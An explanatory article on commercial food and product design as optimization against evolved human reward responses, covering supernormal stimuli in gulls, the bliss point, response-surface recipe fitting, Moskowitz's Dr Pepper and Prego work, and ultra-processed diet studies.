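# Commercial product design as adversarial search against evolved human rewards

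## What does it mean to optimize a product against human rewards?

People who make food, cigarettes, toys and cosmetics, or who breed pets, vary what they sell, watch how people respond, and keep the versions that people like best or buy most. Responses like pleasure in sweetness or tenderness towards a baby's face evolved long before shops existed. Over many rounds, this kind of product design becomes a search for whatever triggers those responses most strongly.

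Mondelez, which makes Oreo and Chips Ahoy biscuits, runs such a search with a machine-learning tool. Its food scientists select the flavour characteristics they want and the tool proposes recipes, as the Wall Street Journal reporter Isabelle Bousquette explained in Marketplace's *Artificial ingredient cooking up new snacks with aid of AI* (2025). Human tasters decide whether a recipe passes. According to HotHardware's *From Algorithms To Appetites*, their verdicts go back into the tool for the next attempt, until the company approves the flavour or drops it. Futurism reports that Mondelez has used the tool in more than 70 products.

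### The search loop

A firm starts from a product and makes several variants of it. People taste, handle or buy the variants, and the firm records a score for each, such as a panel's rating, the share of buyers who come back, or a month's sales. The firm keeps the best variant, without needing to know why people prefer it, and bases the next variants on it. Small gains add up, and after enough rounds the product may be very different from anything the firm would have thought of making at the start. Firms worked this way before they used software for it. Bousquette described the earlier process as trial and error, and the new one as fairly similar.

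Every score in this loop is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what someone really wants. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) describe how this went wrong in Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials wanted fewer rats and paid a bounty for each tail. Soon rats without tails were running about the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had begun farming rats for the money. John and colleagues use the term proxy failure for cases like this, where people optimize for a measure and it becomes a worse guide to the goal.

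A firm uses a panel's rating as a proxy for sales, and the buyer's pleasure is itself a proxy. John and colleagues, for example, treat sweetness as the body's proxy for nutritional value, because a taste receptor responds to molecules that fit it, many of which are sugars. From here on, *reward response* means the liking, wanting or care that a stimulus produces in a person and that steers choice.

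### Where response and benefit part

Let x be a product, described by properties such as grams of sugar, crispness, colour and price. Let r(x) be the response that x produces in a person, and let w(x) be the good that x does that person, counting later consequences. The firm sees r, or a rating or sales figure that tracks it, but rarely sees w.

Suppose a biscuit scores r = 6 for response and w = 5 for benefit. A crisper version scores r = 7 and leaves w at 5. A sweeter version scores r = 8 but lowers w to 3. The firm keeps the sweeter one and doesn't record the drop in w. If the sweeter version had also raised w, the same procedure would have served the buyer well, and much ordinary product improvement is surely like that. The search does harm only when a change that raises r lowers w.

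John and colleagues expect pressure for a proxy to diverge from its goal when two conditions hold: the proxy score has consequences for whatever produces it, and there are many ways to raise the score without serving the goal. They reason that actions that raise only the score often seem to take fewer resources than actions that also serve the goal. They caution that opposing pressures can counteract this one and that some proxies stay informative for a long time. They also say their claim that more complex systems diverge more easily still needs a rigorous test.

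Another objection is that r and w should not be separate functions. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict who takes a drug thereby shows a preference for it. On that view r and w cannot differ, because choice is the only evidence of benefit that counts. John and colleagues reply that this view assumes the answer, though they grant that economists still dispute the point. Like John and colleagues, we assume that people can feel drawn to things that do not benefit them by their own standards, so we write r and w as two functions.

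The same notation applies to artificial intelligence. Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. They then adjust the system towards outputs with higher scores, much as a firm adjusts a recipe towards a panel's ratings. The score can differ from what people want (a later section covers how).

### Old responses, new stimuli

One reason r and w can diverge is *evolutionary mismatch*, where a trait that aided survival or reproduction in past environments works badly in the present one. John and colleagues give the example of the tendency to put on weight easily, which helped people store energy for an uncertain future but persists where food never runs short.

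A mismatch does not always cause harm, however. Aspartame, an artificial sweetener, binds to the sweet receptor and tastes about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugars, so sweetness no longer tracks calories. The receptor fails at its original function, but people choose the sweetener because they want the taste without the calories. John and colleagues note that excessive use has problems of its own, but the example shows why w(x) has to mean the good of the person and not evolutionary fitness.

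An evolved response can be stronger for an artificial object than for the real one, and the clearest evidence comes from birds. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads and bills. They reported in 1950 that the most effective stimulus was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked little like a gull. Biologists call an artificial stimulus a *supernormal stimulus* when it draws a stronger response than the natural one for which the response evolved. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* also recounts classic experiments in which birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg" of the wrong colour.

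The gull work on the rod has held up well. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a related species. In one test chicks pecked at it 21.7 times in 30 seconds, against 17.1 for a model of an ordinary adult head, and in another 20.9 times against 10.4. A further test found no significant difference. Most of the other models in that test had three of the rod's four features (long, thin, red, striped), and Ross-Smith suspects that these models raised the chicks' pecking overall.

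Tinbergen's explanation has less support. He and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the parent's bill as a chick sees it from below. When Ross-Smith built a model of that view, chicks pecked it no more than the ordinary head. She then added the rod's features to the head one at a time. White stripes alone raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1, while extra length or thinness made almost no difference. No gull has white stripes on its bill, so the rod's most effective feature did not exaggerate anything on the parent. The stripes may appeal to a taste for worms and other segmented food, or the response may be an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built. Her experiments could not rule out the second explanation.

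Tinbergen's account of the spot's colour needed more correction. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated his experiments on how the spot's presence, colour and position affect pecking. According to a news report on Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, black spots drew more pecks than red ones under the original method, as they had in Tinbergen's own first data. Tinbergen had not shown each colour equally often, which matters because chicks tire of a stimulus they have seen repeatedly. When ten Cate's group balanced the presentations, red did come out ahead, as textbooks say, though the evidence textbooks give is tidier than what Tinbergen had found. A companion paper, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reprints, documents how Tinbergen changed his description of the data over the years and discusses expectancy bias as a possible cause.

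*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of fish that live in empty snail shells, gives two possible reasons why an animal would prefer something outside the range it meets in nature. Choosing something slightly too large may do less harm than choosing something slightly too small, so a bias towards larger things helps the animal as long as nothing absurdly large is available. Alternatively, the stimulus may happen to excite the senses in a way that selection had no opportunity to correct.

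Exaggerating a cue does not always produce a bigger response, though. Cuckoo chicks are a standard example of a natural supernormal stimulus, with begging calls that drive their foster parents to feed them. But when researchers played those calls to barn swallows, a species that cuckoos seldom use as hosts, the parents did not bring more food, and the males brought less, according to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*. Product testing is how designers find out whether an exaggerated cue works.

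### Liking and wanting

The response r(x) has at least two parts, though we have treated it as one so far. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates *liking*, the pleasure of having a thing, from *wanting*, the pull towards getting it. The two usually occur together but depend on different brain systems. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes liking to a small, easily disrupted network of "hedonic hotspots", and wanting to a much larger, more robust system that uses the signalling chemical dopamine.

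Injection experiments in rats show that a drug can increase eating without increasing pleasure in taste. Peciña and Berridge injected a drug that mimics the brain's own opioids into many sites in the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, and measured how much the rats ate and how they reacted to the taste of sugar. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that the drug raised eating to between two and eight times the baseline at every injection site. It tripled liking reactions to sugar at only one spot, about a cubic millimetre in size, and reduced them at another, even though rats injected there also ate more food.

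The evidence is less direct for human eating, but *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* argues that the same separation between wanting and liking helps explain why cues for palatable food can trigger eating without a matching rise in enjoyment. A taste panel mostly measures liking, but repeat sales also reflect wanting, so a firm that selects on sales can end up with a product that people buy more often without enjoying it more.

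### A peak, an exaggeration and a drug

"Engineered to be irresistible" can describe three quite different practices.

A developer may look for the peak of a response within its normal range. Soup tastes flat without salt and is inedible with too much, so liking peaks at a level in between, which food developers call the bliss point. They can find it without tricking anyone's senses, just as a careful home cook does by tasting. The peak of r may still differ from the peak of w, though it need not.

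A developer may instead push a cue beyond anything in nature, as with the striped rod. Here r becomes a poor guide to w, because no ancestor ever met such a stimulus and suffered for responding to it. Even so, the response to an exaggerated cue can peak and then decline, though the peak lies outside the range that ancestors encountered. When Ross-Smith varied the rod's thickness, pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at both 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12 millimetres.

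Adding an addictive drug differs from adding sugar because the drug can act directly on the reward system, which sugar reaches through the tongue. A later section examines nicotine as an example. John and colleagues describe how drugs that interfere with dopamine signalling lead the brain to overvalue whatever goes with the drug, while sensitivity to dopamine drops, so the user needs larger doses and other activities lose their value. In the notation above, r is no longer a fixed function of x, because today's response depends on how much of the product the person used last month. A taste test in a single sitting won't detect this dependence.

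A single product can combine these practices, and some cases are hard to classify. Aspartame is a molecule that fits a receptor, as many drugs do, but it belongs with the exaggerated cues because the receptor is on the tongue and the brain receives a taste signal.

### Design, blind selection and the word "adversarial"

Mondelez tests its products deliberately, but selection can produce the same result without any testing. Suppose a town has fifty bakeries, each with its own recipe and none doing market research. Customers come to prefer a few of them, the others close, and new bakers copy the survivors. After some decades, the town's bread may suit local appetites very closely without any baker being able to explain why.

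Biology has many parallels. Some marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, and John and colleagues cite a count of 18 newborn opossums competing for 13. How fast an infant reaches a teat serves as a proxy for its health, and marsupial infants have evolved exceptionally strong forearms without any intent to game that proxy. John and colleagues conclude more generally that even random variation will eventually produce whatever raises the proxy most efficiently, regardless of its effect on the goal.

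The distinction between deliberate testing and blind selection matters more for blame than for the product. A firm that runs tests has records of what it varied and what it found, so people can ask what its managers knew. Blind selection may leave no such records. Deliberate testing is also faster. Mondelez claims, according to HotHardware, that its tool takes products from pilot to production trials four to five times more quickly than before.

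The word "adversarial" therefore needs careful handling. In computer security, an adversary looks for inputs that make a system misbehave because it wants the misbehaviour, whereas a biscuit company wants sales. *Oreo maker Mondelez uses AI to create new snack flavors* quotes Kevin Wallenstein, who manages digital research on biscuits at Mondelez, describing the aim as making a product taste the way the consumer wants: "We're not stopping iterating until it tastes like X." That aim involves no ill will, and the target is a particular taste rather than the greatest possible pleasure.

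The word "adversarial" still fits in a narrower sense. The firm chooses the score, tests how buyers respond, and keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not buyers are better off. If buyers' responses have a weak point, persistent testing is a good way to find it, and the firm can exploit it without knowing. Where r and w rise together, the same testing benefits buyers.

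## How do food companies find the recipe people like best?

Food developers usually ask people to taste a small, carefully spaced set of the recipes they could make, fit an equation to the scores, and calculate which recipe should score highest. Often nobody has tasted that recipe yet, so the developers make it and test it.

### A scale for liking

The method requires a numerical measure of liking, usually the nine-point hedonic scale. A taster picks one of nine phrases, from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely", and the researcher codes the answer from 1 to 9. The US Army developed the scale to help plan soldiers' menus. In *History of food acceptance research in the US Army*, Meiselman and Schutz (2003) put the scale first among the accomplishments of the Army's food laboratories in Chicago and Natick, Massachusetts.

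Researchers still disagree about what the number measures. *"I like it!" Preference actions separated from hedonic reactions* (Booth, 2023) points out that Peryam and colleagues, who wrote the phrases in the 1950s, called their questionnaire a Food Preference Scale. Others called it hedonic, which implies pleasure. Booth argues from his own data that a high score shows readiness to choose a food but is not evidence of felt pleasure. If he is right, a panel's rating measures something closer to wanting than the name "hedonic" suggests.

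A firm may not mind which of the two it is measuring, as long as the scores predict what people eat. Some evidence suggests they do. In *Sensory Preferences for Fat and Sugar in Adolescence and Adult Life*, the nutrition researcher Adam Drewnowski reports that students' ratings of sweetened cheese rolls were reliably linked to how many they then ate in the laboratory.

### Why more sugar stops helping

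Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist, joined the Natick laboratories a few months after leaving Harvard. In Retro Report's short film *Bliss Point*, he describes his early research on sweetness. He prepared about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and had people rate how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. As the sugar increased, liking rose to a peak, the bliss point, and then fell.

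*Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models* traces the inverted U to Joseph Priestley in 1775 and Wilhelm Wundt in 1874. Moskowitz extended the idea by looking for a peak across several ingredients at once, after product developers told him such a peak might be worth finding.

The peak in liking varies with the food and the person. Drewnowski describes tests in which children aged 8 to 10 showed no peak and liked the sweetest solution, 20% sucrose (table sugar), best. In another study, fifty college women mildly disliked sugar water, and their liking for it began to fall at 8% sucrose. The same women gave their highest ratings to cake icings that were 60 to 70% sucrose, with up to 25% butter. A developer therefore has to find the right amount of sugar by testing it in the product.

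### Seventeen batches of cookies

Companies rarely publish their equations, but academic food scientists use the same method and publish every step. *Sensory-Driven Formulation Optimization, Physicochemical Properties, Antioxidant Activity, and Structural Characterization* (Zhu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method was used to develop a green-tea cookie sweetened with erythritol, which has almost no calories.

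They began by choosing what to vary and how far. They baked cookies at six levels of one ingredient while holding the others fixed, then did the same for the next. In each case the score rose and then fell, peaking at 7.5 g of tea powder, 40 g of erythritol and 75 g of butter. Baking time and temperature made little difference, so the researchers stopped varying them. They then set a range around each peak and coded its ends as −1 and +1:

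| Ingredient | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: green tea powder | 5 g | 7.5 g | 10 g |
| B: erythritol | 30 g | 40 g | 50 g |
| C: butter | 65 g | 75 g | 85 g |

Three ingredients at three levels each make 27 possible recipes. Zhu and colleagues used a Box–Behnken design, which needs only 13 of them. Twelve of these set two ingredients at their lowest or highest level and the third at its middle level. The thirteenth sets all three at the middle level, and the researchers baked it five times to measure how much the score varies between batches of the same recipe. They baked 17 batches in total.

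Twelve panellists tasted the cookies in separate booths. They didn't know the recipes, received the samples in random order and rinsed with water between them. The researchers spread the tasting over three rounds to limit fatigue. Each panellist scored appearance, colour, aroma, taste and texture. The researchers combined these scores into a weighted total out of 100, with taste counting for 30%.

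The study differs most from commercial practice at this step. The panellists were tea-science students trained to apply written criteria, so their scores measured how well a cookie met the researchers' idea of a good one. A company would normally recruit ordinary buyers and ask how much they liked the cookie.

The researchers then fitted a *response surface*, an equation that predicts the score Y from the coded levels of the ingredients:

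Y = 80.12 + 1.99A − 1.20B − 2.24C + 0.25AB − 0.57AC − 2.19BC − 7.12A² − 7.29B² − 3.91C²

The constant, 80.12, is the average score of the five identical middle batches. The linear terms in A, B and C tilt the surface, and the negative squared terms bend it downwards, which gives each ingredient its inverted U. The product terms allow the effect of one ingredient to depend on the amount of another. For instance, raising erythritol from 30 g to 50 g increased the score slightly with butter at 65 g, from 70.60 to 71.65, but cut it from 70.56 to 62.85 with butter at 85 g. The BC term captures that difference, which tests on one ingredient at a time would have missed.

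### Finding the top

At the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero in every direction. To find the best recipe, one therefore differentiates the equation with respect to each ingredient and sets the results to zero:

1.99 − 14.24A + 0.25B − 0.57C = 0

−1.20 + 0.25A − 14.58B − 2.19C = 0

−2.24 − 0.57A − 2.19B − 7.82C = 0

The solution is A = 0.151, B = −0.037 and C = −0.287. This point is a maximum because the squared terms are all negative and much larger than the product terms. One coded unit is 2.5 g for tea powder and 10 g for erythritol and butter, so the recipe contains 7.88 g of tea powder, 39.63 g of erythritol and 72.13 g of butter. Zhu and colleagues report the same amounts.

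Putting the three values into the equation gives a score of 80.61, but the paper reports 80.35 for the same recipe. Rounding in the printed coefficients is too small to explain the gap. The gap hardly matters in practice, because the scores of the five identical middle batches ranged from 78.19 to 81.85.

The calculated recipe beats the middle one by about half a point, while baking the same cookie again can move the score by more than three. Zhu and colleagues tested their prediction with three fresh batches made a week apart, which averaged 81.07, give or take 1.87. The recipe scored about as well as the equation predicted, but the test can't show that it is better than the middle one, because nobody baked the two side by side.

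The surface is flat only near its top. With the other ingredients at their best levels, the predicted score stays within one point of the maximum when butter is between about 67 g and 77 g. The same is true for tea between about 6.9 g and 8.8 g, but moving the tea 2.5 g from its best level lowers the predicted score by about seven points.

So the two decimal places in "72.13 g of butter" are misleading. The method finds a range of recipes that people like almost equally, and the developer can choose among them for other reasons, such as price, shelf life or health. In the notation of the previous section, r barely changes near its maximum, so a developer could use 5 g less butter and lose about a point of r, whether they cared about w or only about cost.

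### Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper

In 2004, Cadbury Schweppes, which then owned Dr Pepper, used a flat top in this way. It had launched a bright red version of the soda called Red Fusion, which customers hated. The company asked Moskowitz, by then a consultant, to develop a cherry and vanilla version. *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) describes the project, based on an afternoon Moss spent in Moskowitz's offices.

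Moskowitz's team varied three main parts of the recipe: a cherry flavouring, a vanilla flavouring and the sweet syrup that gives Dr Pepper its taste. They prepared 61 formulas, 31 for the regular drink and 30 for the diet one. People in Los Angeles, Dallas, Chicago and Philadelphia tasted samples 3,904 times, an average of 64 per formula, and rested for five minutes between sips. They rated each sample on several measures, including how much they liked it, how strong it tasted and how likely they would be to buy it.

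The results filled a 135-page report. They showed that colour mattered as well as taste, because more Dr Pepper flavouring made the drink darker, and liking fell as it darkened. Plotted against the amount of flavouring, liking formed an inverted U with a broad top, so Cadbury could use 1.69 millilitres instead of 2, about 15% less, and get the same response. Michele Reisner, Moskowitz's vice president for research, told Moss that this would save the company millions.

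Moss adds that the change would mean little to a customer counting calories or grams of sugar. Still, optimization led the firm to put slightly less syrup in the drink, which few critics of the industry would expect. The firm did so to save money, not because the liking scores were higher with less syrup.

### Cream, sugar and solid food

The best-known academic study of this kind varied only two ingredients, fat and sugar. In 1983 Drewnowski and M. R. C. Greenwood gave college-age men and women 20 chilled mixtures of milk, cream and sugar, combining five levels of fat with four levels of sucrose. The subjects' estimates of sweetness and creaminess rose with the sugar and fat content, but a surface fitted to their liking ratings peaked at 9% sucrose and 20% fat.

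That peak was some way from the mixture that people actually rated highest. According to Drewnowski, Brunzell and colleagues (1985), in *Sweet Tooth Reconsidered*, the highest ratings in the earlier study went to heavy cream, at 37% fat, with 10% sucrose. The two answers differ because the equation draws on all twenty ratings and forces them onto one smooth shape. Here the shape was a quadratic in the logarithms of sugar and fat:

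H = a₀ + a₁ log S + a₂ log F + a₃ (log S)² + a₄ (log F)² + a₅ (log S)(log F)

H is liking, S is sucrose, F is fat, and the computer chooses the six coefficients to fit the ratings as closely as possible. When the 1985 team repeated the test, the fitted optimum for subjects of normal weight was 20.7% fat, although the nearest samples they tasted had 11.7% and 37.6%. A prediction in so wide a gap depends heavily on the equation's assumed shape, so developers have good reason to make the predicted recipe and test it.

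The best level of an ingredient in one food may also be wrong for another. *Sugar and Fat* (Drewnowski, Shrager and colleagues, 1989) tested 25 students on sweetened milk and cream. Three months later, 21 of the students tried sweetened soft cheeses spread on white bread. The average sugar level they liked best was similar, at 13% in the milk and cream and 16.6% in the cheeses, but the best-liked fat level rose from 20.1% to 35.1%.

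The students who liked more sugar in the liquids also tended to like more in the solids. There was no such link for fat (a correlation of 0.02), and many students could not judge how much fat the solids contained. If people can't taste how fatty a biscuit is, they have little warning when a manufacturer adds more fat.

### Different people, different peaks

The 20.1% in that study is an average of very different preferences. Its standard error was 3.9 among 25 people, so individual optima had a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points. Researchers have tried to explain some of this variation by differences in body weight and sense of taste.

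The 1985 study compared 15 people of normal weight, 12 obese people and 8 formerly obese people who had kept the weight off for at least a year. The obese group's fitted optimum had less sugar and much more fat than the normal-weight group's, contrary to the common belief that obese people have a sweet tooth. The formerly obese group preferred about as much fat as the obese group, but more than twice as much sugar.

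In *Oral sensory phenotype identifies level of sugar and fat required*, Hayes and Duffy (2008) fitted response surfaces for mixtures of milk and sugar among 79 mostly normal-weight adults. They grouped some of these adults by their response to two bitter substances, quinine and PROP, a chemical that some people taste much more strongly than others.

| Group | People | Best fat level | Best sucrose level | Source |
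|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weight | 15 | 20.7% | 7.7% | Drewnowski and colleagues |
| Obese | 12 | 34.4% | 4.4% | Drewnowski and colleagues |
| Formerly obese | 8 | 35.1% | 10.1% | Drewnowski and colleagues |
| Quinine tastes more bitter | 15 | 30% | 15% | Hayes and Duffy |
| PROP tastes more bitter | 14 | 3.3% | 10% | Hayes and Duffy |

Hayes and Duffy have a plausible explanation for why the two bitterness groups differ about ninefold in the fat level they like best. All their groups liked strongly sweet and creamy sensations, but the people who found PROP more bitter also sensed more sweetness and creaminess in a given mixture, so they needed less sugar and fat to reach the sensation they liked. If they are right, people may share roughly the same bliss point in sensation but need quite different amounts of the ingredients to reach it.

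All these groups are small. In the body-weight comparison, the overall difference among the three groups in their preferred ratio of sugar to fat was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the obese and normal-weight groups differed only in a follow-up comparison.

Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, warn that the nine-point scale, which was designed for comparing foods, can mislead when researchers compare groups of people, because "like extremely" may stand for a stronger feeling in one group than in another. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2006), with Moskowitz among the co-authors, had already argued in *Psychophysics of sweet and fat perception in obesity* that scale labels are a problem for the apparent finding that obese people like fat more.

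This objection applies more to the height of a group's curve than to the position of its peak. If a phrase means more to one group, that group's curve stretches or shrinks vertically but still peaks at about the same recipe. The finding that the obese group's ratings peaked at a higher fat level is therefore more reliable than any claim that they enjoyed the mixtures more.

### Prego and the missing third sauce

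Such differences mean that a single best recipe may suit hardly anyone. Suppose three equally large groups of customers prefer a sauce with a chunkiness of 1, 3 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and each group's liking falls at the same rate with the square of the distance from its favourite. Average liking then peaks at 4, which is too chunky for two of the groups and far too smooth for the third. A developer who looked only at the average would launch this sauce and see a respectable score.

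In the 1980s, Moskowitz worked on Prego, Campbell's spaghetti sauce brand. Moss quotes Malcolm Gladwell's account of this work from a 2004 talk. After months of tasting, Moskowitz found three groups of Americans, who liked their sauce plain, spicy or extra-chunky. About a third of customers wanted an extra-chunky sauce, but no supermarket sold one at the time. Prego launched a line of them, which according to Gladwell took over the market.

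Moskowitz told Retro Report that when you vary the ingredients this way, "there is no one bliss point, there are groups of bliss points." Three or four varieties of Prego followed, and eventually there were 37.

*Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability* reports a test in which 1,208 people tasted chocolate pudding with increasing amounts of sucrose. They fell into three groups. Liking rose with sweetness among the "high" and "moderate" sweet likers but fell in the third group, so an average over all three would describe none of them well.

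Finding these groups helped customers who had been putting up with a sauce they didn't much like, and it gave Campbell more products to sell. Moss points out that in many of the sauces, sugar was the largest ingredient after tomatoes. Half a cup of the traditional version had more than two teaspoons of it.

### Letting a neural network fit the curve

A quadratic surface can have only one peak, and it falls away equally on opposite sides. People's actual liking may be less regular, so some food scientists now replace the equation with a neural network, which can fit more complicated shapes. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations whose settings a computer adjusts until the network's predictions match the data.

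Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of Sugar-Substituted Strawberry Preserve Formulation via Back-Propagation Neural Network*, tried both methods on a reduced-sugar strawberry preserve. They varied the amount of substitute sweetener, the balance between two sweeteners, and the soaking time. Ten trained panellists scored 17 batches in a Box–Behnken design. The researchers fitted a quadratic to the scores, trained a neural network on the same scores, and used the network to predict scores for 29,791 hypothetical recipes.

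After rounding for practical production, the two methods' recipes differed only in the amount of sweetener, which was 45% of the strawberries' weight in the quadratic's recipe and 40% in the network's. In the final test the quadratic's recipe scored 81.63 and the network's 82.72. Gao and colleagues conclude that the network predicts better.

Their data support that conclusion only weakly. The network had seven internal units, which in the usual arrangement means 36 adjustable numbers, but it was trained on only 70% of the batches, or about twelve scores. Its predictions for all 17 batches had a correlation of 0.87 with the real scores, which corresponds to about 76% of the variation, compared with 97% for the quadratic. The researchers acknowledge that the network's ability to generalize is limited.

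The final test favours the network, since the printed quadratic would have ranked the 45% recipe higher. But the repeat trials in that test varied by less than a tenth of a point, while scores for five identical batches earlier in the study ranged from 79.83 to 81.50. It is hard to see why the same kind of panel would become so much more consistent, and a one-point lead is smaller than the 1.67-point spread among those identical batches.

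Neural networks are probably more useful when a company has many ingredients and years of past results, as Mondelez has for its biscuits. Even then, a better model can reduce the number of recipes people have to taste, but it still learns what they like from their scores.

### Getting tired of a flavour

The recipe that scores highest at the first mouthful may not be the one people keep eating. The Army had this problem with field rations, which soldiers eventually found so boring that they threw them away half-eaten. Moskowitz asked soldiers at Natick how often they would like to eat various foods. He told Moss that they liked flavourful dishes such as turkey tetrazzini at first but soon tired of them. White bread never excited them, but they could eat a lot of it without feeling they had had enough.

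People like a flavour less as they keep eating it, and this happens sooner when the flavour is big and distinct. Moss calls this *sensory-specific satiety*. He says manufacturers can limit the effect by blending several flavours, so that the food is interesting enough to attract people but has no dominant flavour for them to tire of. He attributes the success of Coca-Cola and Doritos to formulas of this kind.

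The explanation is plausible, but Moss cites no experiment in which a blended formula kept its appeal longer than a simpler one that people liked equally at first. Coca-Cola and Doritos also have enormous advertising budgets and are on sale almost everywhere, so their sales alone can't show whether the explanation is right.

Ordinary taste tests can't show whether customers will tire of a product, because they are set up to prevent satiety. The Dr Pepper tasters rested between sips to restore their taste buds, and the students in the 1989 study spat out each sample. In the 1985 study, people gave much the same ratings shortly after a meal as after 6 to 12 hours without food. To find out whether customers will tire of a product, a company has to give them whole servings, or send them home with a supply and ask again after some weeks.

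### Delicious or addictive?

Critics have blamed the bliss point for making food addictive, which Moskowitz denies. "Does it make you addicted to food? Absolutely not," he told Retro Report. "It just makes it delicious." He told Moss that he had no moral qualms about the work. He also said that he had worked on more healthful foods and that the industry could do far more to curb obesity.

He describes the method fairly. A liking curve shows which recipe people enjoy most, and the same procedure produced a reduced-sugar strawberry preserve and a cookie without table sugar. A developer can use it with whatever ingredients and limits the employer chooses. But his "absolutely not" does not follow from the scores, because ratings of a few sips with rests in between don't show whether someone will find it hard to stop, or will keep buying a product they wish they didn't. Testing that requires experiments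 that measure how much people eat when they can have as much as they like.

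## Do foods tuned for liking make people overeat?

In 2018 Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health ran the best-known experiment on how much people eat when they can have as much as they like. His volunteers ate about 500 more calories a day on factory-made meals than on simply prepared ones, yet rated the two diets about equally pleasant. Researchers have argued since then about where the extra calories came from.

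### What counts as ultra-processed

Hall chose his menus with NOVA, a system that Carlos Monteiro and colleagues developed in Brazil. It sorts foods into four groups: unprocessed or minimally processed foods, such as fruit and plain yogurt; cooking ingredients, such as oil and salt; processed foods, such as cheese and canned vegetables; and ultra-processed foods. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* (Oosterlinck and Segers, 2026) quotes NOVA's description of the last group as "industrial formulations typically with five or more and usually many ingredients." This group includes soft drinks, breakfast cereals, crisps, factory-made pizza and reconstituted meat. Ultra-processed foods supply roughly 55 to 65% of the calories people eat in the United States and Britain.

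The group includes many whole-grain products as well as soft drinks, and other definitions of highly processed food identify different people as heavy eaters. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) describes a comparison of four systems on the diets of 7,447 people in Spain. Researchers ranked these people by how much highly processed food they ate under each system and divided them into fifths. When NOVA was compared with each of the other systems, fewer than a third of people fell in the same fifth under both, against 20% expected by chance. Heavier eaters had a higher body mass index under NOVA but not under the other three systems.

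Oosterlinck and Segers looked for a property unique to ultra-processed food, such as softness, energy content, price or shelf life, and found none. Ultra-processed foods do score higher on these properties on average and combine more of them. An experiment that switches people between ultra-processed and other diets therefore changes many properties at once.

### Thresholds for hyper-palatable food

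Tera Fazzino, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, proposed a definition based on nutrients. Her team collected foods that researchers had described as hyper-palatable and used nutrition software to work out what they contained. Under her definition, a food is hyper-palatable if it meets any one of these pairs of thresholds:

| Pair | Thresholds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | Over 25% of calories from fat, at least 0.30% sodium by weight | Bacon, pizza |
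| Fat and sugar | Over 20% of calories from fat, over 20% from sugar | Cake, ice cream |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | Over 40% of calories from carbohydrate, at least 0.20% sodium by weight | Crackers, bread |

De Moraes, Hay and colleagues (2023) applied them in *Hyperpalatable Foods Consumption in a Representative Sample of the General Population*. They subtracted sugar and fibre from the carbohydrate figure and left out drinks, which the definition does not cover.

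A cake icing with 65% sugar and 25% butter by weight, like the ones the college women in Drewnowski's study liked best, is hyper-palatable because sugar and fat each supply over 20% of its calories. In 100 g of icing, the sugar supplies 65 × 4 = 260 kcal. Butter is about four-fifths fat, so the icing contains about 20 g of fat, which supplies 20 × 9 = 180 kcal. Of the 440 kcal in total, 59% comes from sugar and 41% from fat.

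The sodium thresholds are based on weight. The snacks in Hall's ultra-processed diet had 1,454 mg of sodium per 1,000 kcal and 2.80 kcal per gram, so 1,000 kcal of them weighed 357 g, of which 0.41% was sodium. They also got 44% of their calories from fat, so as a group they pass the fat-and-sodium test. Hall's unprocessed snacks as a group pass the fat-and-sugar test, with 42% of calories from fat and 38% from sugar. But a group average can mislead, because a mixture of raisins and nuts can pass even though raisins have almost no fat and nuts have little sugar.

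Many ordinary foods meet these thresholds. *Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk* (Valicente, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of the foods in a US government database qualify. De Moraes and colleagues found that people without eating disorders in Rio de Janeiro got 56% of their calories from such foods.

The endocrinologist David Ludwig thinks the idea is circular. In *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, Ludwig (2026) argues that researchers call foods hyper-palatable because they have nutrient combinations linked to overeating, and then explain the overeating by saying that the foods are too palatable. He is right that the thresholds can't explain why people overeat, since they are based on fat, sugar, starch and salt content rather than on how much anyone likes the food. But researchers can still use them to predict that people will eat more at meals with more of these foods.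 They can test that prediction and separately ask the diners how much they liked the meal.

### Four weeks on a hospital ward

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) report the 2018 experiment in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. Ten men and ten women lived on an NIH ward for 28 days, each spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Researchers provided about twice the calories each person needed, as three meals a day and snacks at all hours, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they wanted. CSPI, a US consumer group, shows pictures of an ultra-processed meal of hot dogs, baked chips, blueberry yogurt and a cranberry drink, and an unprocessed meal of cod, a baked potato, salad and broccoli.

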